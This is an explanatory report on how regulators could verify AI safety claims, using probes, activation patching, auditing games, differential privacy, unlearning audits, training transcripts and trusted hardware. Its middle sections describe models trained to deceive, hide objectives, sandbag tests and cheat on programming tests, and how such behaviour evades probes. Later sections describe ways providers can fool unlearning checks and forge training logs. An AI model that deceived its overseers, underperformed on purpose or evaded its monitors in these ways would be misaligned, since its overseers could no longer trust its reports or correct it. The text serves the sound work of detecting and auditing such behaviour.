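To find out whether the model uses the information, the evaluator has to interfere with the computation. In *activation patching*, the evaluator runs the model on one input but replaces some of its activations with activations recorded on another input.

Suppose the assistant has a 99% probability of refusing a request for Maria Nowak's home address. The evaluator runs a similar request for the address of the town hall and records the activations at layer 20. The evaluator then repeats the request about Maria, but replaces the activations at that layer with those from the town hall request and lets the model compute the rest as usual. If the probability of refusal falls to 10%, the patch has an effect of 89 percentage points, so the refusal depended on something in the replaced activations.

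The evaluator can also patch in the other direction, from Maria's request to the request for the town hall's address. If the assistant then refuses to give the address, the patched activations are enough to cause a refusal. The evaluator needs to test many pairs of requests and run control patches of the same size at random places, because any large disturbance can change an answer.

Researchers have already studied refusals this way. In a 2024 study described by Barez and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on requests it should answer from those on requests it refuses. The difference is a direction in activation space, and shifting the model's activations along it strongly changed how often the model refused.

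A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because a model may carry the same information along several paths. Even when researchers identify mechanisms behind a behaviour, these typically account for 60–80% of its variation, according to Barez and colleagues. The unexplained part could include unusual requests that the model fails to refuse.

### Comparing the model before and after safety training

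A provider can support the claim that its safety training produced the refusal by comparing the model before and after that training. The evaluator runs the same requests, probes and patches on both versions. The earlier model may already distinguish private addresses from public ones, since its earlier training data contained a great deal about both. In that case, the safety training only connected this distinction to a refusal, and the patch should have a large effect in the later model but little in the earlier one.

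Evaluators can also compare two versions of a model without knowing what to look for. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method called Watch the Weights, which subtracts the old weights from the new ones and finds the directions that changed most. It then flags inputs whose activations line up unusually well with those directions. Another method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs both versions on ordinary text and averages the difference between their activations over the first few tokens. A language model then uses the result to describe what the fine-tuning was for.

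A regulator can't tell from the published scores which method is better, because they measure different things. Researchers scored Watch the Weights by how many triggered inputs it caught, and the Activation Difference Lens by how well its description matched the purpose of the training. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can also raise false alarms, because some tools report a concept as new when fine-tuning has changed only how the model represents it.

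Comparing a model with a clean reference model can also reveal tampering. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) sorts altered models into four classes by the traces the changes leave in their activations. In models with no safety training, harmful and harmless requests don't produce clearly distinct activations. In another class, the model's behaviour changed but its middle-layer features apparently did not. An inspector who probed only those layers could conclude that the safeguard was intact.

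### How well probes catch deceptive answers

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested linear probes on strategic deception. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the probes detected 95–99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a deceptive answer scores higher than an honest one, was between 0.96 and 0.999.

Probes seem to work better on more capable models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reported accuracy above 90% on deceptive arguments from larger models trained to reason, but no better than chance on those from models with 1.5 billion parameters.

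A probe's performance can collapse when the lies differ from those in its training data. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on several kinds of lie told by one model. With a fixed threshold, a standard linear probe caught 99% of lies when the model was instructed to convince the user of something false about itself. It caught 10% when the model concealed that it knew the user's gender, and none when the model denied having dangerous knowledge. The AUROC there was 0.13, so the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

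The model's activations probably still contained the information. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a new probe on examples from that setting, using activations from a follow-up question, it scored 0.95. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) likewise found that no single probe suited every kind of deception. Matching the probe to the type of lie raised the score on one dataset from 0.374 to 0.697, a clear improvement but still a poor score.

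A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate when few false positives are allowed. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, studied AI agents that carry out everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. They compared each agent's report with the record of what it had done, and trained a probe to detect false claims. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%.

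Those false-positive rates were per turn, and tasks averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate would produce at least one in about 15% of honest 16-turn tasks. The probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed transcripts of Gemini's work. The method can therefore be used without Gemini's weights, but it can't reveal anything that Gemini computed and left out of the transcript.

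All these studies need answers correctly labelled as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only be reacting to the name, and one told to play a liar may only be following instructions. A probe that detects these cases perfectly might still miss a model that deceives its developer for reasons of its own.

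### When bad answers are rare

Even an excellent probe gives mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare enough. Suppose a probe catches 95% of bad answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones, and one answer in 10,000 is bad. In a million answers, the results would be:

| | Bad answers | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

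Of the 10,094 alarms, 9,999 are false, or about 99 in 100. If half the answers were bad, as in many test sets, about 99 in 100 of the same probe's alarms would be correct. A provider could truthfully report the test-set figure and badly mislead a regulator about how the probe performs in use.

The probe would still be useful for choosing which answers to check. Reviewers would read about 10,000 answers instead of a million and find 95 of the 100 bad ones. But one alarm would not be enough reason to block a user's account or declare a model deceptive. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

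### Auditing games

In an auditing game, auditors look for a fault that researchers have planted in a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers would be scored and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective.

Seth and Sankarapu report that in the auditing game, the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team that had no access to the data. Data access may have made the difference, so the game doesn't show how much the tools contributed. The game also produced methods that don't involve reading activations. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things the model has learned to conceal as an assistant.

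Auditors did worse in a later game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners five models. Two deliberately underperformed in tests, and three were harmless but had odd behaviors meant to confuse the auditors. After 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and probes, the team had classified one model correctly. It had missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as underperforming. The probes did better than the other methods, but the odd behaviors caused false positives.

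In a second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it also improved some harmless ones, so improvement did not prove concealment. A regulator that wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, as long as the training brings out the model's full ability.

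AuditBench repeated the exercise on a larger scale, using an AI agent to audit 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These included flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for one country's interests. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%.

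That tool has another model write many varied openings, which the audited model continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format. It doesn't read the audited model's internals. Tools that read or altered activations helped the agent with some models and made it less successful with others. One of them, meant to make models more honest, reduced its success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then admitted to faults they didn't have.

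How a model learned its behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing.

All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. The sandbagging game suggests that false accusations could be a serious problem.

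### Planted objectives and natural ones

Planted objectives may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Researchers usually plant them with short, narrow fine-tuning, which can leave a strong trace in the activations even when the model processes unrelated text. An unwanted objective that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more thinly through the model. Auditors in a game also know that someone may have planted an objective, and they often know what kind.

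But planting a fault can also make a model harder to read. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that narrow training had damaged some test models' ability to hold a normal conversation. In one set of 19 models, a simple tool for reading activations worked better on those that had kept more of their general abilities. A tool's success rate on planted faults may therefore be higher or lower than its success rate on natural ones.

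### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labelled examples of the property they detect. *Sparse autoencoders* were supposed to help when nobody knows what to look for. A model can represent more concepts than it has activations at a layer, so each activation contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a much longer list. Researchers then examine the texts that activate each feature and give it a label, such as "street addresses".

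Sparse autoencoders have sometimes worked well in audits. One AuditBench model was secretly hostile to AI regulation, and an auditing agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat access and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But Sheshadri and colleagues found little benefit overall. For detecting lies, Moustafa and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features did about as well as ordinary activations, and Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which simple probes did better.

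A sparse autoencoder can miss the property a regulator cares about because it is trained to reproduce the model's activations, not to isolate that property. The property may be split across several features or lost in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training the autoencoder twice from different random starting values can also produce different lists of features. Even when the features provide a correct clue, the agent examining the model may not follow it up. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code and missed the cheating.

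### Finding a mechanism and failing to find one

If evaluators locate a mechanism and change it, and the model's behaviour then changes as they predicted, they have good evidence that the mechanism exists and affects that behaviour, and other people can repeat the experiment. If evaluators find nothing, the mechanism may be absent, or they may have looked at the wrong layer, used the wrong examples or overlooked another path to the same behaviour.

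A regulator might again start from a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If auditors would find such an objective 58% of the time and never report one in a model that has none, a search that finds nothing reduces the chance to about 4.5%. If they would find it 22% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. These success rates come from tests on planted behaviours, so the true reduction could be smaller. Theory also shows that some planted behaviours can escape any efficient test.

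A positive finding can also be wrong. Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently complex probe can appear to find a property in random noise, so simple probes are preferable and a finding needs support from an intervention.

### What a regulator could accept today

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which providers would submit a probe, a patching result and a before-and-after comparison along with their ordinary refusal tests. The combination is sensible because a provider could train a model to satisfy a probe without making it safer, but would find it harder to satisfy all three checks that way. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible in secure hardware for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but think full patching is not yet feasible there for models above 405 billion.

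An authority could accept evidence from the model's internals as support for the safety claim about the address assistant. Suppose a probe recognises requests for private addresses in English, French and German, patching shows that refusals depend on what the probe detects, and this dependence appeared during the safety training. The provider then has a reason to expect refusals for wordings it never tested. If the signal is weak in Polish, the authority can test Polish requests next. These findings don't measure how often the assistant fails, so the 3,000 requests are still necessary. If a provider claims that a model has no hidden objectives, a thorough internal search, like thorough testing, is only evidence that the provider was careful.

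A standard would first need better thresholds. Seth and Sankarapu suggest a minimum AUROC of 0.95, but the probe in AgentDecept exceeded that and still missed 30 of 37 deceptive cases at a false-positive rate of 1%. A standard should instead set a minimum detection rate at a stated false-positive rate, and specify whether that rate applies to each answer, turn or conversation. The false-positive rate should reflect how rare the behaviour is likely to be once the model is in use.

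*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) argues that auditing tools should be benchmarked like the models they examine, because an audit's success depends on which tool is used and how the model was trained. The test set should include harmless models and models in which researchers have installed faults in several ways. Barez and colleagues write that researchers often report selected examples and leave out failures or comparisons with simpler methods. A standard could require evaluators to choose the layer and the examples in advance, or to report every layer they tried.

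It would also have to specify when a result expires. Further training can move a mechanism to other parts of the model without changing the behaviour, so a probe that worked on version 2.1 of the assistant may fail on version 2.2.

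## Verifying how the model was trained and that it is the model in use

Behavioural tests and probes examine a finished model, but a provider can also offer evidence of how it made the model. This evidence is strongest for personal data, because one training method mathematically limits what the model can reveal about any single record in its training data. No comparable limit exists for refusals or honesty, and the training records can show at most that the provider followed its training procedure.

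### Differential privacy

Suppose a provider trains a model twice, once with a web page that gives Maria Nowak's address and once without it. Training involves random choices, so either run could produce many different models. Differential privacy limits how much the page can change the probability of any result. A training method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for all datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one record and for every set *S* of possible results,

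Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

The smaller ε is, the less any one record can affect the result. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation use a similar comparison, but the proof here covers every record at once and does not require training the model twice. Many systems use a looser version that adds a small number δ to the right-hand side to allow for rare results that break the limit.

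The formula also limits how much an observer can learn from the weights about whether Maria's page was in the training data. They can multiply their initial odds by at most e^ε, which is about 7.39 for ε = 2 and δ = 0. An observer who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, can reach odds of 7.39 to 1, or about 88%. One who starts at 1% can reach only about 7%. With ε = 10, an observer who starts at 50% could reach 99.995%, so the guarantee would be very weak.

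Disclosures have the same limit. If models trained without the page would complete "Maria Nowak lives at" with her address once in a million tries, models trained with it would do so at most 7.4 times in a million. This holds for every method of attack, including those not yet invented.

#### Clipping and noise

In ordinary training, the software computes for each example a *gradient*, a list of numbers that gives the direction and amount to change each weight to reduce the error on that example. It averages the gradients of a batch of examples and changes the weights accordingly. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and leave a visible trace.

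Differentially private training adds two steps. The software first *clips* each gradient, shrinking any that exceeds a maximum length to that length. It then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. Clipping limits how far Maria's page can move the weights in one update, and the noise is large enough to obscure a movement of that size. The model still learns patterns that thousands of pages share, because their gradients add up.

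#### VaultGemma

Google used this method to train a language model with 1 billion parameters (weights). Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, called it the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The model's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips. Each step used about 518,000 text sequences, since a large batch helps shared patterns stand out from the noise.

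The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. Google's team sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. If Maria's address appeared in seven sequences, the combined limit would be ε = 14, which would allow an observer to become practically certain. This is an upper bound, and the model may reveal far less. But a provider can't tell Maria that ε = 2 protects her address unless it knows how often the address occurs.

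In a separate test, the team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted near-copies. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorised some text.

Training VaultGemma to protect privacy considerably lowered its quality. It scored 11% on a set of trivia questions, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size. Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma as comparable in usefulness to non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports an average factual accuracy on science topics of 39.5% for VaultGemma and 50.4% for the non-private model. A hospital might reasonably refuse to use a model that gets so much wrong.

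Some providers apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which takes less computation than applying it throughout training. Sinha and colleagues warn that this protects only the fine-tuning data. If the model memorised someone's address during its original training, private fine-tuning doesn't erase it, and calling the model "private" would be misleading.

### Why a proof still needs an audit

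A proof applies to the training method as written, but the code may do something else. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) examined a published method whose developers claimed ε = 0.21 for a model that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers mislabelled a test image, put a checkerboard pattern in one corner, and added it to the 60,000 training images. They then trained 100,000 models with the image and 100,000 without it.

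They guessed that the image had been in a model's training data if the model's error on it was below a threshold. They guessed "yes" for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it, a ratio of about 28. If ε were 0.21, the ratio should not exceed about 1.23. After allowing for chance, they concluded with near certainty that ε was above 2.79.

The cause was a mistake about averaging. The code divided the noise by the batch size, but an earlier step had already accounted for the batch size, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers acknowledged the error. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other projects, so a regulator shouldn't treat this one as isolated.

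Their audit used far more models than it needed. A thousand would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence, in about eight hours on one graphics processor. But nobody can train a large language model a thousand times. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) describes newer audits that need only one training run, because the auditor plants many artificial records, known as canaries, in the same run.

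For example, an auditor could invent records for 1,000 people with addresses, called canaries, and toss a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, someone who hasn't seen the coin tosses guesses which records were included. If ε is 2, each guess has at most an 88% chance of being right, so about 880 correct guesses would be consistent with the claim and 950 would refute it. The auditor has to plant the canaries before training starts, so an authority that first hears of the model at its release can't use this test on it.

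An audit that finds no violation doesn't confirm the guarantee, because testing another record or using a better attack might have revealed one. Audits that check only inputs and outputs also work poorly on training systems with many different components, according to *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026). The paper proposes "gray-box" audits, which inspect some of the software's internals to locate the faulty component.

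#### What to check in a claim of differential privacy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has written guidelines for evaluating such claims. The draft, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), arranges the things to check as a pyramid, in which each layer depends on the ones below. The final version (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) was published in March 2025, with changes that NIST says made the wording more precise.

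The top level contains ε and the *unit of privacy*, which is what counts as one record. Two guarantees with the same ε can differ greatly if one protects a single page and the other protects everything about a person. The draft calls ε ≤ 1 a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and experiments have shown that values near the upper end don't always protect people. VaultGemma's ε of 2 is therefore fairly strict, but its unit of privacy is small.

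The correctness of the algorithm, the usefulness of the results and possible bias come below these. Noise tends to hide small groups more than large ones, so an authority might check whether a private model works much worse in a language that is rare in the training data.

The lowest layers concern security, access and data collection. If a thief copies the original web pages, the privacy of the model trained on them no longer protects anyone. An authority that wants to rely on a provider's ε should therefore ask for the unit it applies to, the training code, an audit, and evidence of how the provider stores the raw data.

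### Proving that a record is gone

Maria may send an erasure request to a provider that has already trained its model without differential privacy. Deleting her page from the dataset does not change the model's weights. The provider could retrain the model from scratch without the page, but doing so for every request would be too expensive. As a compromise, it could divide the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers, so that an erasure request requires retraining only one model. Cheaper methods of *approximate unlearning* adjust the existing weights until the model resembles one trained without the page.

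Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that comparing the new weights with those of a retrained model can't verify unlearning, because different data can lead to the same weights. Each training step averages the changes that the examples in a batch would make to the weights. If one batch contains two examples that would change a certain weight by +3 and −1, and another contains two that would change it by +2 and 0, the average change is +1 in both cases.

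A dishonest provider could exploit this by finding every batch that contained Maria's page and replacing each one in the training log with a batch that changes the weights in nearly the same way. The log would then show how to reach the existing weights without training on her page. The provider could claim to have unlearned the page, even though the weights were unchanged and the model would still complete the sentence with her address.

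Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. They conclude that the only claim about unlearning an auditor can check is that the provider ran a particular procedure designed for outside scrutiny. Differential privacy is also a property of the procedure, and nobody can establish it by inspecting one finished set of weights.

Forging may be less of a threat in practice than the argument suggests. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing methods don't match the original gradients closely enough, so a verifier can easily detect the forgeries. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports this with a mathematical analysis showing that data points that could be swapped in unnoticed are rare. It leaves open whether a provider could deviate over several steps and repair the difference later. Logs therefore seem harder to forge, but these results don't provide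 a way to prove unlearning from the weights alone.

#### Checks that a provider can fool

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, warns that a dishonest provider can target checks on a model's weights as well as its behaviour. Zhou, Zhu and Liu demonstrated this for checks on behaviour in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026), mainly with image classifiers. One trick was to change only the last stage of the model, which turns its internal results into an answer. The other was to use software that recognised questions about the supposedly deleted records and returned answers typical of data the model had never seen.

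Checks that used only the model's outputs accepted these fakes about 97% of the time. A check that compared the model's activations before and after the supposed unlearning rejected nearly all of them. However, Zhou and colleagues assumed that the activations the verifier received came from the submitted model, which a regulator would have to establish separately.

Honest providers also have trouble with unlearning, the removal of particular data from a trained model. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. None met all four of the paper's criteria, which were to remove the requested data, preserve the model's other abilities, avoid revealing to outsiders what had been removed, and give the provider evidence of the deletion. For that evidence, the provider compares the probabilities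 that the old and new models assign to the deleted text. To check it, an authority would have to repeat the computation with both models.

The proposed remedy is also a problem for someone like Maria because it keeps the original model in use. That model drafts each answer, and software rejects the draft if the unlearned model assigns it a much lower probability. The original model's weights may still contain her address, and the software amounts to an external safeguard. This might stop the disclosure, but a claim that the provider had deleted her address from the model would be false.

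Some unlearning methods come with a proof that the resulting model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data, with the difference measured by ε, as in differential privacy. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited two of these methods and several that have no such proof. They found nothing that contradicted the proofs. For the other methods, they showed that ε often had to be above 50 or 60, which amounts to no protection. An authority should prefer methods with proofs. However, the experiments used small image and text datasets, and the audit requires repeated training, which would be very expensive for a large language model.

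### Training transcripts

If regulators need to verify the training procedure, the provider needs a record of it. In a scheme called *proof of learning*, the provider saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. It also records the batches used between checkpoints and all the settings. To check the training between two checkpoints, a verifier loads the first, repeats the training on the recorded batches and compares the result with the second.

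The two will rarely be identical because different chips round numbers differently, so the verifier accepts a small difference. This tolerance leaves some room for cheating, and Thudi and colleagues point out that a successful check shows only that the recorded step is plausible.

A verifier can rerun a random sample of the training segments instead of all of them. Suppose the log has 1,000 segments and the provider faked ten. Rerunning 100 randomly chosen segments would catch at least one fake with a probability of about 65%, and rerunning 300 would raise this to about 97%. If the provider faked only one segment, even 300 reruns would probably miss it. The checkpoints also need a lot of storage. One checkpoint of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 1,000 take about 16 terabytes, not counting the data and other information needed to resume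 training.

Fine-tuning is much easier to verify. The hypothetical provider says it trained its assistant on 20,000 refusals. One pass through them in batches of 32 takes 625 training steps, and a verifier could repeat every step. If the resulting model matched the current one, that would be good evidence that this fine-tuning produced it from the earlier model. The verifier could also read the examples and would notice if, say, none were in Polish.

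The verifier needs the training data and intermediate weights, which companies guard closely, so the rerun may have to take place on the provider's premises. An embedded evaluator would be well placed to do it.

Providers also need a convenient way to keep such records. According to *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026), evidence is often months old by the time an auditor asks for it. The paper presents a tool that runs alongside the training code, records the software and hardware in use, and computes a *hash* of the data and the final weights. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string.

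They tried the tool on a credit scoring model trained on 1,000 records and on a medical imaging system, both tiny compared with language models. The first author works for the company that makes the tool. More importantly, the tool runs on the provider's own computers, so a dishonest provider could edit the records. Requiring the provider to deposit the hashes with a third party during training would limit its ability to do so.

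### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

In principle, a provider can prove how it trained a model without revealing its data or weights. It would use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for showing that a computation on secret inputs was correct. The provider first publishes hashes or similar commitments that fix the data and the starting weights. It then translates each training step into equations and produces a proof that the new weights satisfy them. The regulator can check the proof without repeating the training.

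The proof verifies the arithmetic, but the provider still chooses the inputs. A provider that had swapped Maria's batch for a forged one could produce a valid proof for the forged training. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which applies zero-knowledge proofs to unlearning, therefore adds defences against two known ways of forging, though someone may still find another.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers as orders of magnitude slower than its own approach, which relies on special hardware. Training a model takes vastly more computation than producing an answer, so a regulator probably couldn't get a proof covering the whole training of a large language model. A proof for a short fine-tuning run on a small model is more realistic.

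### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what's inside. The chip also contains a secret key, which it uses to sign a record of exactly which software it loaded. Anyone can check the signature on this record, called an *attestation*, with the manufacturer's public key.

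Schnabl and colleagues built a system for running safety tests this way. The provider sends its encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The provider never sees the questions, so it can't train the next version on them, and the auditor never sees the weights. The enclave runs the test and publishes the overall result, with hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. An authority can then be confident that the result came from running that test on that model.

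They tried it with Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit in the enclave. They sent 500 prompts for each of three tests and compared the enclave with an ordinary graphics processor running the uncompressed model.

| | Enclave, compressed model | Graphics processor, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Speed in tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
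| Correct answers in a knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much, mostly because it used a general-purpose processor, which is slow at this work. This might still be acceptable for the address assistant. If each of the 3,000 tests took 100 tokens, the enclave would need about 45 hours and cost around $17. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on graphics processors with the same protections to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use.

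Later hardware has already reduced the slowdown. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built *KNOX*, a test environment for AI agents, on protected Intel processors and Nvidia H100 graphics processors, using models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their checks added less than 1% to the running time, and the hardware protections themselves add less than 7%, according to benchmarks they cite. KNOX is designed for the "regulatory sandboxes" that the AI Act requires member states to set up, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision.

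In KNOX, a planning model lists the actions an agent should need for a task, such as fetching product reviews and emailing a summary. A monitor then blocks any action that doesn't match the list. The enclave signs a record that includes all allowed and blocked actions and hashes of the models involved. Regulators in several countries can check the same record independently. If the monitor often has to block an agent's actions, regulators also learn that training has not made the agent reliable.

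Another part of KNOX uses a language model to judge whether an agent's disclosure of personal data complies with privacy law. The judge blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the three agents, but only 82% of those by the third. It also blocked 4% to 10% of lawful disclosures. The attestation shows which judge made each decision, but not whether the decision was correct.

Trusted hardware also shifts trust to its manufacturer. Researchers have broken such protections, including with devices that intercept traffic between the processor and memory. Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks that require physical access. That exclusion matters if the provider owns the computers, because its staff can open them. An authority could require the test to run in a data centre that the provider doesn't control.

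Neither system attests the training itself. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that theirs could be extended to fine-tuning, which would give a signed record that a particular model, dataset and program produced a particular new model. Training the largest models is harder to cover because it uses thousands of chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the protections on graphics processors did not yet work across several processors at once, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this.

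Petrie and colleagues proposed going further by putting AI chips in tamper-proof cases. A second processor in each case would observe the chip and sign statements about its work, such as how much computation a training run used or which techniques it involved. The case would wipe its secret keys if someone tried to open it. They considered some version feasible, but it was only a proposal, and they expected early versions to compromise on security.

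#### A true record of a bad recipe

Transcripts, zero-knowledge proofs and attestations can all be accurate and still provide little evidence of safety. If the provider's 3,000 test requests used made-up names, an enclave would certify a perfect score even though the test was worthless. The attestation also wouldn't show whether the assistant refused only because it recognised the test.

Verifying a model's training also does not fully show how it will behave. A verified log of the 20,000 refusals would not show how the model treats requests that differ from them. A complete and accurate record of OpenAI and Apollo's safety training would not have revealed that sabotage could return under adversarial prompts.

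These methods help with a different problem, a provider that lies about what it did. With them, an authority can rely on the provider's test results without taking its word for them, and can concentrate on whether the tests were any good.

### Linking the tested model to the model in use

Even if the authority is satisfied with the tests of version 2.1, it still has to know that customers are using that version. The simplest check is to compare the hash of the weights recorded in the test report with the hash of the weights on the provider's servers. Changing even one weight changes the hash.

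A provider could compute the hash from one file and run another. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the model that serves customers also runs in an enclave, which compares its hash with the published test record and stops if they don't match. This check would also catch mistakes, such as an engineer installing the wrong version. Each answer can come with a signature that links it to the model and its test result. If the assistant gives out Maria's address, she can use the signature to prove which model did it.

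The provider can change how the assistant answers by adding web search or editing its standing instructions, and the hash of the weights will stay the same. The test record should therefore also include hashes of the instructions, the list of tools and the filter settings.

Providers often compress a model before release by storing each weight with fewer bits. This changes the model's hash but most of its behaviour only slightly. Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave compress the model and sign a record linking the compressed version to the original. They regard a test of the compressed version as a valid approximation for the full model, which seems too generous when testing refusals. In their toxicity test, the compressed model in the enclave gave about 12 toxic answers out of 500 and the uncompressed one about 13. That is reassuring, but the sample is far too small to detect a small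 change in a rare failure. The signature proves where the compressed model came from, but the provider should still test it.

#### When to test again

Providers of the most capable models must already update their Model Reports after certain changes. For the address assistant, an authority and the provider could agree in advance on a list of triggers.

| Change | New hash for the weights? | What to test again |
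|---|---|---|
| Further fine-tuning, whatever its purpose | Yes | Refusals in every language the claim covers, and any probes of the model's internals |
| Compression | Yes | The same requests on both versions, especially those where the original came close to disclosing an address |
| A new tool, such as web search or memory | No | Refusals with the tool on, for people whose addresses the tool can find |
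| New standing instructions | No | Refusals under the new instructions, including in long conversations |
| A new or altered output filter | No | How often the whole product discloses an address |
| No change by the provider | No | A fresh sample at regular intervals, because new websites and new tricks appear |

To keep claiming a rate below 1 in 1,000, the provider has to repeat all 3,000 tests on each new version. Weekly updates to the assistant would require about 156,000 tests a year, which automated testing makes affordable.

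#### Models with public weights

Later fine-tuning can remove a trained refusal, either on purpose or as a side effect of training for something else. If the weights are public, the provider can't prevent this or find out about it. The provider's evidence then covers only the file it released, which anyone can identify by its hash. A hospital that runs that file unchanged can rely on the provider's tests to the extent that its tools and instructions match those used in the tests. A company that fine-tunes the file has made a different model, which needs its own tests.

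Differential privacy still holds after fine-tuning, because its limit applies to anything that anyone later computes from the weights. Someone who downloads VaultGemma can train it to answer every question about private people, but this can't make it reveal more about a sequence in Google's training data than the original guarantee allows. For a model with public weights, keeping addresses out of the training data or limiting what the model learns from them therefore protects people much better than teaching the model to refuse.
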